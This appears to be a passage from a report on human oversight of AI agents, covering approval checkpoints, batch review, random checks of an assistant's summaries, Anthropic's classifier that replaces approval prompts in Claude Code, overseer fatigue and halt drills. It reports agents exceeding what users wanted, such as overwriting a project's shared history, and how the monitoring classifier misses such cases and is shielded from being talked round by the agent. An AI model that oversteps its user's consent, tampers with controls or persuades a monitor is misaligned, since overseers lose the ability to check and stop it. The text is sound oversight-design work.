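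At an approval checkpoint, the agent stops and waits for a person to approve its next step. Singapore's media and technology regulator suggests checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users set. The benefits agent might stop before writing to an employer, since the letter would reveal that a worker has claimed benefits. Monitoring puts a human "on the loop", which means the agent keeps working while a person watches and can step in.

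In batch review, a person looks at many of an AI system's actions together. A caseworker who sees a day's 400 document requests in one list may notice that 60 of them ask for a form the office abolished last year. She would probably miss this if she approved the requests one at a time between other tasks.

The fourth mode is AI-assisted oversight. For example, another system might read the agent's log and point out where the agent departed from its plan. This raises the question of who checks the assistant. Bengio and colleagues list ways of verifying AI supervisors among their research priorities.

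A person can check the assistant with random tests like the one Zhang and colleagues describe for a conference schedule. Suppose the assistant summarises a long hardship file for the caseworker. Each check has at least a 50% chance of exposing a false summary, and she wrongly rejects a true one in 2% of checks. After five checks, she accepts at most about 3% of false summaries and about 90% of true ones. After ten, she accepts at most 0.1% of false summaries but only 82% of true ones. Extra checks therefore make her reject more true summaries, even if she has plenty of time to run them. Zhang and colleagues prove their bounds mathematically, but their simulations used a second language model instead of a person.

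Bengio and colleagues also recommend that an organisation relax its approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. If a caseworker finds no fault in 300 randomly chosen document requests, the office can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are faulty. That result doesn't apply to letters to employers, and the count should start again when the supplier changes the model. Agents that keep learning in use are harder still to assess, because the agent now running may not behave like the one that was checked. Bengio and colleagues count these among the unsolved problems.

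### Replacing approval prompts with a classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its users before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. In auto mode, a language model classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to approve an action. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without the classifier's approval.

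The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. It makes a quick first judgement that leans towards blocking, then reconsiders whatever it would block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to make the decisions again.

The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed change hasn't agreed that it may overwrite the project's shared history. The record may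 not show what the user meant, so the reliable way to find out is to ask.

In a larger test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's stayed flat. But the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had little to lose, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The test is strong evidence that routine approval is a poor safeguard, but weaker evidence about engineers protecting their own systems. Anthropic says switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

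Suppose, for illustration, that these rates held for the benefits agent, which makes 20,000 requests a month, 40 of them harmful. Reviewers like the testers would let through about 35 of the 40. A classifier that misses 17% of harmful requests would let through about seven, and it would block the other 33 along with 80 harmless requests. Reviewing these 113 blocked requests for ten minutes each would take a caseworker about 19 hours a month.

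Anthropic's figures also suggest that human review is more useful for plans than for single requests. Users reject only 3% of single requests, but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste, but they show that users read and judge the plans. The benefits office could likewise ask caseworkers to approve the agent's plan for a type of claim, and leave the individual steps to automatic checks.

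### Whether people can do what remains

This division leaves people with less work, but the work is harder. A caseworker who receives only the disagreements gets the most difficult claims one after another, and no longer decides the ordinary ones that taught her the job. Mitchell and colleagues note that to approve an agent's actions, a person must know the task, foresee side effects and keep track of the agent's plan, and that current software isn't built to support this. They recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that preserves their skills.

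Ghanem accepts the problem and wants organisations to schedule practice without the machine and regularly measure how many planted errors people catch unaided. Deciding 100 ordinary claims a month without the machine would take a tenth of each caseworker's time, which may be hard to justify in a budget. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a software executive cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent.

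Ghanem also hypothesises that when there are many actions, auditing a sample will catch more errors than approving each one. This isn't obviously true. Reviewers who read all 10,000 decisions and catch only 13.6% of the 500 errors still stop 68, while a perfect audit of 500 random files finds about 25. The audit does better only if the office uses those errors to find and remove their causes. His framework as a whole is also untested, since he reports no new experiment, and it leaves each organisation to decide what counts as a high or low score.

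People who believe the state owes a claimant a human judgement object instead that two machines can refuse her without anyone reading her file. In the EU, the GDPR generally forbids such refusals unless a law authorises them or the claimant consents. An office without such a law could still let the systems grant claims when they agree, but it would need three caseworkers to review the 3,000 refusals properly.

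Of the three human functions, the power to halt the system is the easiest to have in theory but not in practice. Suppose the office sends 500 decision letters each working day, and once someone notices a fault, staff need three days to reach the director, persuade her and stop the system. By then 1,500 more letters have gone out. Ghanem therefore wants organisations to run halt drills, time them, and make sure a halt can take effect before the harm occurs. If a drill takes three days, the office can hold refusals for four days before posting them, or find out why the halt is so slow.

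The director may also hesitate because stopping everything would leave thousands of people without a decision. Bengio and colleagues describe milder steps, such as slowing an agent down, pausing it or cutting off its access to one resource, and want the controls placed where the agent can't tamper with them. If the fault affects only self-employed claimants, the director could pause those 1,000 claims, which one caseworker could decide in a month. She is much more likely to do that than to shut the whole system down.

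An automatic monitor could also trigger the halt, for instance if refusals rise by 50% in a day. Ghanem allows this as long as a person sets the threshold and is accountable for it. The office would still need caseworkers who can decide claims the next morning, and the best way to find out whether it has them is to run a drill in which they do so.
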